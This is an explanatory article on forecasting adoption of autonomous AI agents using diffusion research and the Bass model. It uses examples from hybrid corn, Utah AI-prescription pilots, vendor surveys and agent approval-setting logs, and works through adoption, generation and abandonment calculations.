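# Forecasting the spread of autonomous AI agents with diffusion research

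## What is being forecast and what diffusion research studies

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a company's database, to carry out a task over several steps. The practical question is what share of consumers, and what share of firms, will by a given date trust an agent to take actions with real effects without prior approval.

Booking a trip shows how an agent differs from a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about a weekend in Lisbon gets a list of flights and hotels and then has to book them. An agent with permission to spend compares the fares, chooses one, fills in the passenger's name, pays with a stored card and books the hotel, and the traveller finds out when the receipts arrive. A wrong date from the chatbot wastes a few minutes of the traveller's time, but the same mistake by an agent may leave them with a non-refundable ticket.

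Some travel-booking agents do all the searching and form-filling but don't pay until the traveller agrees. They use tools but have no authority to pay on their own. An agent's authority is what it may do without a person agreeing first, counting only actions with real effects, such as paying, sending, deleting or approving. Authority comes in degrees, and a forecaster has to choose which degree to forecast.

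Counts of people who use the technology in some form are a poor guide to the answer. For example, *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) reports that 70 percent of American households used some form of electronic banking in 1995, mostly to receive direct deposits, but only a small fraction used newer forms such as bill paying. Both groups had adopted electronic banking. Adoption means the first time a person or firm takes up a technology, so a claim about adoption is only as exact as its description of the technology. Adoption also differs from sales, because a household that buys a second television adds a sale but no adopter, and from how often or how heavily people use the technology.

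Diffusion research is the study of how new technologies and practices spread through a population. According to *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004), sociologists stress norms and social ties, many economists treat diffusion as the sum of individual cost-benefit calculations, and marketing researchers look for ways to encourage purchases and detect success early.

### Where the field came from

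Hybrid corn is seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. It yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than the ordinary varieties, and American farmers could buy it on a substantial scale from the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain why some parts of the country took it up so much earlier and faster than others. Almost everywhere the data followed an S-curve, a path of cumulative adoption that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Griliches used the logistic, a simple curve of this kind:

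P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P(t) is the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in year t. K is the ceiling, the level at which the share finally settles. In forecasts of adopters, the ceiling is usually written m and is the number or share who will eventually adopt. The slope b sets the speed, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. With a ceiling of 100 percent, an area goes from 12 to 88 percent in four years if the slope is 1, and in eight years if it is 0.5. Griliches summarized hundreds of local histories with these three numbers each, and found that profit explained much of the variation in them.

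Early adoption figures for agents may reflect whether suitable products are available as well as whether people are willing to use them. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) defines an area's starting point as the year in which it had 10 percent of its corn acreage in hybrids. Parts of Iowa got there in 1936, and some parts of Alabama only after 1948. The South started later because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, seed companies went first to the largest markets, and good hybrids began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s. Likewise, a hospital without agents in 2026 may distrust them, or it may have found none that works with its records.

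Ceilings on adoption varied as much as dates. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100 percent of the acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but only about 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where the seed was unprofitable on poorer land. Griliches added that a ceiling can move when the product or the market improves. Almost no farmers planted their whole farm with hybrid seed on the first try, so the share of farmers who had tried it would have been well above the share of acreage planted with it.

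In *Technical change and the rate of imitation*, Mansfield (1961) studied how 12 innovations spread among firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, reports that it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation. In Mansfield's model, the proportion of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in a given period depends on how many firms already use it, how profitable it is and how much capital it needs. Profitability and capital cost typically accounted for nine tenths of the variation in how fast innovations spread, though 12 innovations is a small sample for such a strong result.

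Mansfield also studied how long a firm takes to finish switching to a new technology once it has started. Metcalfe reports that in a later study of 30 railroads, over 70 percent needed more than eight years to replace steam with diesel completely, and 10 percent needed more than 14. Mansfield later summarized the evidence in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, writing that firms that started late tended to switch faster once they had started, and that large firms tended to start before small ones. For agents, the gap between starting and finishing could be very wide. A company that lets an agent pay one supplier's invoices has adopted agents, even if clerks still handle every other supplier's.

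In a 1962 book, the sociologist Everett Rogers combined research from many fields and grouped adopters by when they adopt. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation*, a teaching page, lists the usual shares: innovators 2.5 percent, early adopters 13.5, early majority 34, late majority 34 and laggards 16. These shares are a convention that Rogers set by dividing a bell curve of adoption dates at fixed distances from its average. They are therefore the same for every product that spreads, and a forecaster cannot use them to predict whether a product with a few enthusiasts will reach the majority.

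Rogers's list of what makes an innovation attractive, which Hall sets out, is more useful for prediction. It includes the innovation's advantage over what people have now, its fit with their habits and norms, its complexity, how easily they can try it, and how easily they can judge the trial. Agents are probably easy to try, since a user can start with a small errand. Judging the result is harder when the agent's worst errors are rare, because a user who sees a hundred correct bookings learns little about a fault that occurs once in a thousand.

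Takeoff is the point at which slow early sales turn into rapid growth. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers placed it at about 10 to 20 percent adoption, when enough people have the innovation for word of mouth to spread it. Some products never take off. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats Rogers's example of the Dvorak keyboard, a 1932 alternative to QWERTY that never displaced it, even after computers removed the mechanical reason for QWERTY's layout.

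In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, Bass (1969) gave marketing researchers an equation in which the chance that someone who has not yet bought a product will buy it now rises with the number of people who already have. Bass tested the equation on historical data for eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. The paper also included a long-range forecast of colour television sales, and the model became the standard tool because Bass used it to predict future sales as well as describe past ones.

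### Why adoption follows an S-curve

People's slowness to adopt does not by itself explain the slow start of an S-curve. Suppose each person who has not yet adopted has a fixed chance of doing so each month. The largest number then adopt in the first month, when the most people are left to do so, and the curve rises fastest at the start and then flattens. Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, proved that this remains true however much people differ in their slowness.

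Copying is one possible explanation for why adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. If people adopt a product after meeting someone who already has it, the rate of new adoption is proportional to the share of people who have the product multiplied by the share who don't. At 1 percent adoption, this gives 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. At 50 percent, it gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so adoption grows about 25 times as fast. At 99 percent, the result is back to about 0.01 because almost nobody is left to persuade. This explanation works even if everyone has the same income and tastes and the price never changes.

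An S-curve can also arise without any contact between people. Households differ in income and need, so each has its own threshold, the price at which the product becomes worth buying. For example, households might value a device at $500 on average, with the values following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $150. If the price starts at $800 and falls by $150 a year, the share willing to buy rises from 2 percent to 16, 50, 84 and 98 percent. Growth is fastest in the middle of this S-curve because most households' thresholds lie there. Hall and Khan treat copying and thresholds as the two leading explanations for the S-curve and note that the two together reinforce its shape.

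For agents, the barrier that has to fall may be something other than price. A traveller may refuse to delegate a booking until errors become rare enough, or until the card company promises to refund them. If thresholds like these govern adoption, the forecaster mainly has to predict error rates, refunds and liability rules. Last year's number of users matters less, though it would matter a great deal if people adopted by copying others. Young points out that some combination of thresholds and falling prices will fit any rising curve, so the threshold model has no predictive power until the forecaster knows something about both.

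People can also copy selectively, by waiting to see how things turned out for others. In Young's model, optimists adopt at once, and sceptics gradually follow as they see the optimists' results. People adopt later if they started out more pessimistic or more certain of their view, and sooner if the true benefit is larger. When evidence takes time to build up, as with a drug that patients must take for years, adoption slows before it speeds up, because the optimists have all adopted before their experience is long enough to convince anyone else. Adoption of AI agents could slow in the same way if firms want a year of clean audits before they let an agent approve payments, and observers could easily mistake the slowdown for failure.

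Young thinks early data can help show which process is driving adoption. Under pure contagion, the percentage growth in adopters falls steadily from the start, however much people vary, but growth can start out faster than exponential when people wait for enough others to adopt first. Metcalfe is more doubtful about inferring causes from adoption curves, because profitability, supply and the product itself change as the product spreads, and the old technology may improve in response. Metcalfe's caution should probably carry more weight for agents for now, because the data series are short and the products change within months. An apparent change in growth may reflect a better model or a different survey question.

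Both routes to the S-curve also leave out the value of waiting. Hall argues that people choose between adopting now and adopting later, and that costs they cannot recover make delay sensible while the benefits are uncertain. Once people have paid those costs, they have less reason to go back, which is why adoption curves seldom fall. Hall's exceptions are fads and some business practices, such as quality circles, where much of what adopters put in was their own time and effort. Permission for an agent to spend money may be another exception. A user can grant it in a minute and withdraw it just as quickly after one bad purchase, so the number of users who have ever granted it could keep rising while the number who still do so falls.

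### From the curve to a forecast

The hype cycle, from the research firm Gartner, is a better-known picture of how technologies develop. It describes expectations of a new technology rather than its adoption, and Gartner claims that these expectations rise to a peak, fall into a trough and then recover to a plateau.

To forecast adoption, a forecaster first decides which actions count, at what level of authority, and whether one trial is enough. The forecaster can then build a curve with the Bass model and check how forecasts of that type, and claims from the hype cycle, compared with later events. Every S-curve assumes that the product succeeds, so the next step is to allow for failure. Consumer virtual reality is a useful case because forecasters kept expecting a takeoff that did not come. Agents have little history of their own, so the forecaster also takes the missing numbers from the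 curves of analogous earlier technologies, and adjusts them if there is good reason to expect agents to spread faster or slower. Consumers and firms need separate estimates because a person risking a plane fare and a company risking its accounts face different costs and rules. Finally, the forecaster combines the estimates into dated probabilities and scores them when the data arrive.

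## Deciding what counts as adoption of an agent

Suppose a company has software that reads its suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and fills in the bank transfers, and a clerk approves each transfer. One forecaster counts the company as an adopter because an agent does most of the work, while another doesn't because no money moves until the clerk approves. Both definitions are reasonable, but nobody can score a forecast made under one with data collected under the other.

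### Four levels of authority

Most arrangements between a person and an agent fit one of four authority levels. For an agent that handles invoices, they are:

- Suggests: the agent recommends which invoices to pay, and a clerk pays them.
- Acts after approval: the agent prepares each payment and sends it once a clerk has agreed.
- Acts and is reviewed afterwards: the agent pays, and a clerk checks every payment later.
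- Acts without routine review: the agent pays, and people look only at a sample of payments or at those that cause trouble.

The agent gains authority only when the clerk's check moves from before the payment to after it.

One agent in a Utah medical pilot may pass through three of these levels within a year. On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began offering adults in the state prescriptions for topical acne treatments, which an AI selects from a face scan and a questionnaire. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, and *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) gives the company's plan for each. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it, so the agent acts after approval. In the next stage, which covers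 up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case later. After that, doctors check a sample of cases, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

The sampling stage is the hardest to classify. ABC News reports a monthly sample of 10 percent of prescriptions, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly check. If the sample is 10 percent, doctors don't look at the other 90 percent unless something goes wrong, so the stage belongs under "acts without routine review". A forecaster who counts any sampling as review would put it one level lower. A question about authority therefore has to specify the share of actions that a person must check.

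To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must also last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the sampling stage can't begin before December 28, 2026, and may never begin.

One agent can have different levels of authority for different types of action. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser explains that the company's clinicians, not the AI, handle any medication that isn't topical. A forecaster who asks only whether "AI prescribes without a doctor" would miss how narrow the permission is.

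Headlines can also overstate an agent's level. Another company, Doctronic, began a Utah pilot in December 2025 in which an AI handles repeat prescriptions. The following month, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to state officials in April about their concerns. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The answer to the question "Will an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor by March 2026?" would have been yes based on the news report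 but no based on the state's account.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the share of people or firms that use agents at all. Depth is the share of these users' tasks that agents handle at a given authority level. A farmer in Griliches's study who tried hybrid corn on one field immediately increased the breadth of its adoption, but increased the depth only a little.

Measuring the depth of adoption also requires choosing a denominator. A company might let an agent pay any invoice under $500 without approval. If most of its invoices are small, the agent could handle 80 percent of the payments but only 10 percent of the money. The share of payments is better for predicting how much clerical work will disappear, and the share of money is better for predicting how much a faulty agent could lose.

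### Why surveys of firms disagree

Survey estimates of the share of firms using agents range from 17 to 88 percent. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell agents or advice about them, so the estimates are more useful for showing how much definitions matter than for setting the starting point of a forecast.

Gartner sells research and advice to technology executives. Its *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17 percent of organizations had deployed AI agents and more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. Gartner calls the source its 2026 survey of chief information officers (CIOs), but it collected the answers in May and June 2025 (Gartner, 2025), so the 17 percent figure was about 18 months old by December 2026.

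In the same two months, Gartner also surveyed 360 managers in charge of business software. According to another Gartner (2025) release, 75 percent of them were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight. That figure includes firms only considering such agents, so the share that had deployed them was presumably lower. Among marketing technology leaders, 81 percent were piloting or already using agents, according to a third Gartner (2025) release.

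Two of the highest figures come from companies that sell the software. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, reported on a survey by CrewAI, whose product helps firms build and manage agents. *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents* (Steele, 2026) presents a survey for Zapier, which sells workflow automation. *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026), from PYMNTS, a publisher of payments news and research, gives a much lower figure.

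| Survey and sponsor's interest | Respondents | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, sells technology advice | 2,501 CIOs and technology executives worldwide, May–June 2025 | Has deployed agents | 17% |
| Gartner, as above | 360 business software managers, firms with 250 or more staff, May–June 2025 | Piloting, deploying or has deployed some form of agent | 75% |
| Gartner, as above | The same 360 managers | Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |
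| PYMNTS, publishes and promotes research on AI and payments | 60 chief product officers, US firms with revenue of $1 billion or more, November 2025 | Piloting or fully using agents | 23% |
| CrewAI, sells agent software | 500 senior executives, firms with 5,000 or more staff, 2026 report | Already using agents | 65% |
| Zapier, sells automation software | 513 US managers and executives, firms with 1,000 or more staff, September 2026 | Using or testing agents | 88% |
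| Zapier, as above | The same 513 people | Has agents in production | 71% |

Agents improved a great deal between mid-2025 and late 2026, so timing explains some of the differences between these estimates, but it can't explain all of them. In October 2025, only four months after Gartner finished collecting the data for its 17 percent figure, Zapier's previous survey found agents in production at 40 percent of large firms. Zapier surveyed only managers who had used AI at work, at firms with at least 1,000 employees, and both restrictions probably raise its figure.

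CrewAI's results are hard to reconcile even with each other. Of the executives surveyed, 65 percent said their firms were already using agents, but 81 percent described adoption as fully scaled or actively expanding. Some must have been describing plans or have understood the two questions differently.

The PYMNTS survey is too small to be strong evidence, since the 11.7 percent of product chiefs who were fully using agents were only seven people. Its results also changed sharply within months. The share of product chiefs who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3 percent in August 2025 to 63.3 percent in November, though being willing to grant autonomy does not mean having granted it. PYMNTS's *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution* reports that the share with no plans to adopt agents halved from 90 to 45 percent between June and August, then was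 unchanged in November. Attitudes at billion-dollar companies may have changed that quickly, but differences in who answered could produce the same pattern.

Zapier's survey comes closest to measuring depth. Among leaders whose firms use agents, 30 percent reported that the agents complete more than 60 percent of their assigned tasks without human intervention. This doesn't measure authority, because the most common uses in the survey were summarizing documents and extracting data, which an agent can do unaided without paying, sending or deleting anything. In finance, the share of firms using agents rose from 24 to 41 percent in a year, but Steele points out that this doesn't mean the agents can spend company money.

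A change between rounds of the same survey is usually better evidence about adoption than a difference between two surveys. Zapier's production figure rose from 40 to 71 percent with similar samples and the same restrictions, which is fairly good evidence of growth among large firms. However, as more managers use AI at work, more of them qualify for the survey, so the population it covers changes a little each year.

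### How much freedom users give agents

Usage logs record what people let an agent do, which a manager answering a survey may not know. The most detailed published study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses the company's own data on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

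Anthropic reads this as trust growing with experience. Selection could explain part of it, because people who dislike the agent's work are less likely to stay for 750 sessions. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time and leave out those who quit early.

Many of the more experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching Claude Code work and stepping in. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stop. The logs don't show whether these users also read the finished code, so a session on automatic approval could belong to either of the two levels at which an agent has authority.

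The median turn of unattended work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the new users, and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work, may explain the decline. A forecast that extended the autumn trend would have been wrong within weeks, even if no individual user had become more cautious.

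Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions outside Claude Code, taken by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Almost half were in software engineering. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic can't see checks that its customers carry out later. Still, the figures suggest that in early 2026 most agent activity had little to do with the payments and approvals that worry finance departments.

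The share of sessions run with approvals off can differ from the share of people who turn approvals off. If nine people each run one session a week with approvals on, and a tenth person runs 27 with approvals off, then 75 percent of sessions run with approvals off, but only 10 percent of people use that setting. The difference could be large for coding agents because heavy use is common. Anthropic found in a later analysis that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

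By summer 2026, approving an agent's actions had become close to a formality for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid testers by placing one plainly dangerous command among each person's ordinary requests, and only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic was arguing for a replacement for these requests, and the testers were not risking their own projects, but the result fits what developers report. The programmer Willison, commenting on the announcement, agreed that people tire of constant requests and that having them click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

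These findings make the level "acts after approval" harder to apply, because a clerk who approves everything unread in effect lets the agent act on its own. Researchers can observe what check the settings require but rarely how carefully people read what they approve. For a forecast, it is therefore more practical to classify agents by the required check and treat its quality as a separate question.

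On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An automated check now blocks actions that look risky, and the rest go ahead without a person's approval. In late October the company began extending the default to most of its other apps. Users who had never changed their settings went from approving actions in advance to letting the agent act first, but not because of other people's example or a change in their own view of the risk. An adoption curve could show such a change as a sudden jump, which a forecaster could have anticipated only by predicting one company's decision.

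### One set of firms, five adoption rates

Suppose 1,000 firms could use an agent to pay their suppliers. Of these, 400 have no agent and 200 are testing one. Another 180 use one regularly but have a clerk approve every payment first. Another 150 let the agent pay and have a clerk check every payment afterwards. The remaining 70 let the agent pay without routine review, and 20 of those do so for most of their invoices.

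| Definition of an adopter | Firms that qualify | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses or tests an agent for invoices | 600 | 60% |
| Uses one regularly | 400 | 40% |
| Lets it pay before a person agrees | 220 | 22% |
| Lets it pay without routine review | 70 | 7% |
| Lets it pay most invoices without routine review | 20 | 2% |

The choice of respondents can widen the range of adoption estimates further. If a survey reaches only the 150 largest firms, and 132 of them use or test an agent, the measured adoption rate will be 88 percent.

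One rate can also change without the others. Suppose 150 of the firms testing an agent start using it regularly over the next year, with a clerk approving each payment. Regular use rises from 40 to 55 percent, and the other rates in the table stay the same. If instead 100 of the firms that now approve payments in advance switch to checking them afterwards, the share whose agents pay before a person agrees rises from 22 to 32 percent, but a survey of who uses agents would show no change.

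To measure depth of adoption, suppose every firm has the same number of invoices. Among the 70 firms that let the agent pay invoices without routine review, the 20 heavy users let it pay 80 percent of their invoices this way and the other 50 let it pay 10 percent. The average is 30 percent for the 70 firms but 2.1 percent for all 1,000, because the other 930 let it pay none this way.

### Writing a question that data can settle

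A forecaster should settle six things before estimating any probability:

- Unit: people, firms, tasks or sessions. Nolla's pilot is one firm or several hundred patients, depending on the choice.
- Authority level: the type of action, the lowest level that counts, and whether a sample or an automated check qualifies as review.
- Minimum use: how many actions, over what period. A minimum excludes trials, and a recent period excludes users who have since withdrawn permission.
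- Population: the country, the size of firm, and whether firms that use no AI are included.
- Date: when the behaviour has to occur, as distinct from when someone publishes the figure or what year appears in its title.
- Source: who will publish the answer, and what happens if they stop or change the wording.

The question "Will most companies trust agents with money by 2028?" fails all six criteria. A better question is whether, between October and December 2028, at least 10 percent of US firms with 1,000 or more employees will each have an agent pay at least 100 supplier invoices without a person approving the payments first.

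The data source is the hardest part of the forecasting question to fill in. None of the surveys in the comparison measured how many firms let an agent pay before a person approves the payment. A statistical agency such as the US Census Bureau samples businesses of all sizes and has no agents to sell, but its data can settle the question only if it asks firms whether their agents have that authority. Otherwise, the forecaster has to commission a survey or choose a narrower question that a payment company's or software vendor's logs can settle. Either way, the question should include the survey wording or the definition used in the logs before anyone makes a forecast, along with a rule that cancels it if the data never appear.

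## Building a forecast with the Bass model

Suppose 1,000 firms could let an agent pay their suppliers without waiting for a person's approval. To forecast how many will do so by a given date, we need to estimate how many will ever do it and how quickly they will start. The Bass model separates these estimates. The ceiling, m, is the number of firms that will eventually adopt, and F(t) is the share of those firms that have adopted t years after launch. The number of adopters after t years is m × F(t).

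### The equation

One equation determines the shape of the curve:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The left side is how fast F rises, as a share of the ceiling per year. On the right, 1 − F is the share of eventual adopters who have not yet adopted, and p + qF is the yearly rate at which each of them adopts. The coefficient of innovation, p, stays the same no matter how many others have adopted. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much the rate rises as adoption spreads. Advertising and press coverage affect adoption through p, and recommendations from existing users affect it through q.

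In the Bass equation, everyone who has yet to adopt has the same p and the same q, although Langrené and colleagues describe the model as dividing adopters into innovators and imitators. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010) point out in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* that the model assumes a uniform population in which everyone is connected to everyone else.

If nobody has adopted at launch, the solution is:

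F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Here e is the constant 2.718. New adoptions peak at time t*, where ln is the natural logarithm:

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If q is smaller than p, this formula gives a date before launch, so adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn give blockbuster films as an example in *The Bass Model*.

### A worked example

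The averages forecasters usually cite are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. They come from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which covers 213 applications from 15 articles. Some of the articles used the same data, so the averages are based on fewer than 213 independent cases.

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 firms will eventually let an agent pay first. At launch F is zero, so firms adopt at a rate of 3 percent of this ceiling per year, or 9 firms. Once 10 percent of the 300 have adopted, the annual rate for each remaining firm has risen from 0.03 to 0.068, and about 18 firms a year are adopting. Adoption peaks after ln(12.67)/0.41, or about 6.2 years, at about 33 firms a year. By year 5, about 99 firms have adopted, which is 33 percent of the ceiling and 10 percent of all 1,000 firms. By year 10, about 244 have adopted, which is 81 percent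 of the ceiling and 24 percent of all firms.

Cutting p to 0.003 without changing q moves the peak to about 12.6 years and reduces adoption by year 5 to about 4 percent of the ceiling, or 13 firms. Adoption is slower because, although imitation is as strong as before, there are almost no adopters to imitate for years.

The value of p matters much less once adoption is under way. Suppose a survey finds that 45 firms, 15 percent of the ceiling, already let an agent pay first. The curve with the higher p reaches that level after three years, and the curve with the lower p after just over eight. Five years after reaching it, the first curve is at 65 percent and the second at 55. A forecaster with a reliable measurement of current adoption can therefore start the forecast from that point on the curve. This also avoids deciding when agents "launched", which is hard because they grew out of chatbots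 and older automation software.

### Estimating p, q and m

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds few quantitative diffusion models for AI. Anyone forecasting the spread of agents therefore has to estimate the Bass parameters from a short run of data or borrow them from other products.

Bass estimated them by ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting an equation to data. If N is the number of adopters so far, the model implies roughly that:

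new adopters in the next period = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

In the worked example, this is 9 + 0.35N − 0.00127N². A forecaster who fits such an equation to past adoption gets three coefficients and can use them to solve for p, q and m. The ceiling, here 300, is the value of N at which the predicted number of new adopters reaches zero.

Nonlinear least squares fits the S-curve directly by finding the p, q and m that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the data. Many researchers now prefer it, according to Langrené and colleagues. Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed adoption dates most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* (Schmittlein and Mahajan, 1982) used this method to calculate standard errors for the parameters, and it outperformed ordinary least squares on data for eight innovations.

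Early data lack information about the ceiling, and this matters more than the choice of method. The worked example predicts 11, 26, 45 and 70 adopters at the end of the first four years. A curve with p = 0.015, q = 0.34 and twice the ceiling (600 firms) predicts 11, 25, 45 and 70. No survey could distinguish the two. By year 10, however, the first predicts 244 adopters and the second 353, and the gap keeps growing. The data reveal the ceiling only when growth begins to slow. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) reports a Bass forecast that missed later adoption by 47 percent on average, and attributes the error to data that did not yet show an S-shape.

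Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling separately, for example from a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and fitting only p and q to the adoption data. They require at least four observations. Estimating the ceiling separately makes the fit more stable, but the forecast then depends on the survey. Maier and Scherer (2026) note in *Predicting future insurance markets* that people may struggle to judge how useful an unfamiliar technology would be to them. A finance director who has never used an agent may have no idea whether the firm will let one pay suppliers in 2035.

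In Bayesian updating, the forecaster expresses uncertainty about p, q and m as a probability distribution. The initial distribution, called the prior, is based on similar products and expert judgement. As data arrive, combinations of values that predicted them well become more probable. Maier and Scherer applied the method to privately owned electric cars in Germany. Their program draws many combinations of parameters and simulates an adoption path for each, with random fluctuations that are largest when sales are highest. The spread of these paths reflects both uncertainty about the parameters and ordinary variation from year to year.

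Suppose a forecaster gives the 300-firm ceiling a probability of 70 percent and the 600-firm ceiling 30 percent. Updating on four years of data will hardly change those probabilities, because both curves fit the data equally well. The weighted average forecast for year 10 is about 277 firms, and it comes almost entirely from the forecaster's initial judgement about the ceiling. By year 7 the curves predict 165 and 190 firms, so new data can begin to shift the probabilities.

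Before launch there are no adoption data, so forecasters usually borrow p and q from analogues, earlier technologies that seem similar, and take m from a survey. For instance, *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) set p at 0.002 for every level of automation in every scenario, based on studies of earlier car technology. If a forecaster did the same for the four authority levels, only q and m could reflect the difference between an agent that suggests payments and one that makes them without review. Published values of p and q come mostly from products that succeeded, so Lilien and colleagues warn that using these values produces favourable forecasts for almost anything.

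### Falling prices and marketing

The basic equation contains no price, although most new products get cheaper as they spread. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, added price and advertising in what marketing researchers call the generalized Bass model:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF) × x(t)

The multiplier x(t) is 1 while price and advertising hold steady, and rises above 1 when the price falls or advertising increases. Suppose each 1 percent fall in price speeds adoption by 1 percent, and the price falls by 20 percent a year. Then x(t) is always 1.2, and adoption after five years matches the level the original curve reaches after six. In the worked example, adoption by year 5 rises from 33 to 44 percent of the ceiling.

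The basic model can fit so well without a price because p and q can absorb a constant multiplier. Multiplying both by 1.2 gives exactly the same curve as a multiplier of 1.2, so a forecaster who ignores prices will estimate p = 0.036 and q = 0.456 and won't notice a problem. The fit will fail only when the price stops falling at its usual rate.

For agents, a forecaster could put error rates or refund terms into x(t) alongside price, but would have to guess how strongly each one affects adoption. The multiplier changes only the speed of adoption, but more reliable agents would probably raise the ceiling too, as better seed did for hybrid corn. Lilien and colleagues mention versions of the model in which the ceiling depends on price and on uncertainty about how well the technology performs.

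### New generations of a product

When a better version appears, some buyers skip the old one and others switch. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, gave each generation its own Bass curve and let the new generation take users from the old. With two generations and one unit per user, the numbers of users are:

first generation = m₁F₁(1 − F₂)

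second generation = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

F₁ and F₂ are the curves for the two generations, each starting at its own generation's launch. The first generation's ceiling is m₁, and m₂ is the number of additional users only the second can attract.

The first generation could be an agent that needs approval for each payment, with a ceiling of 300 firms. Three years later, vendors release one whose payments are reviewed only afterwards, which raises the total ceiling by 100 firms. If both have the average p and q, 131 firms use the first kind in year 8 and 98 use the second. By year 13, 53 use the first and 310 use the second. Anyone who tracked only the first kind would report a collapse, even though total use rose from 229 firms to 363.

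This version assumes that every user of the old generation eventually moves to the new one, which is reasonable if the new product is simply better. The assumption is doubtful for authority levels, because some firms' auditors may always insist on approval before payment. The forecaster would need a separate ceiling for those firms.

### Users who stop

The basic model was designed for durable goods and counts first purchases, so its curve never falls. An agent is closer to a service, which people can stop using. Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, therefore added an abandonment rate, δ, the share of current users who leave the service each year. If F now stands for current users as a share of the ceiling, the equation becomes:

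dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + q(1 − δ)F) − δF

The last term removes the people who leave. The factor 1 − δ weakens imitation because the model assumes that only users who stay recommend the service. Those who leave become potential users again and may return at the same rate as people who have never tried it adopt it. Libai and colleagues made this assumption partly because some disappointed customers returned to online banking when it improved, though the researchers had little evidence on how often former users come back.

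They put abandonment at 8 percent a year for American mobile phones, 16 percent for online banking and 16.5 percent for cable television. Applying 8 and 16 percent to the worked example, with q still 0.38, gives the following shares of the ceiling:

| p | Abandonment per year | Using in year 5 | Using in year 10 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | None | 33% | 81% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 8% | 25% | 58% | 79% |
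| 0.03 | 16% | 19% | 39% | 57% |
| 0.003 | None | 4% | 26% | 100% |
| 0.003 | 16% | 2% | 7% | 51% |

At 16 percent abandonment and the higher p, about 60 percent of the ceiling will have used the agent by year 10, but only 39 percent will still be using it. Two surveys taken in the same month could therefore correctly report different figures if one measures any use to date and the other measures current use.

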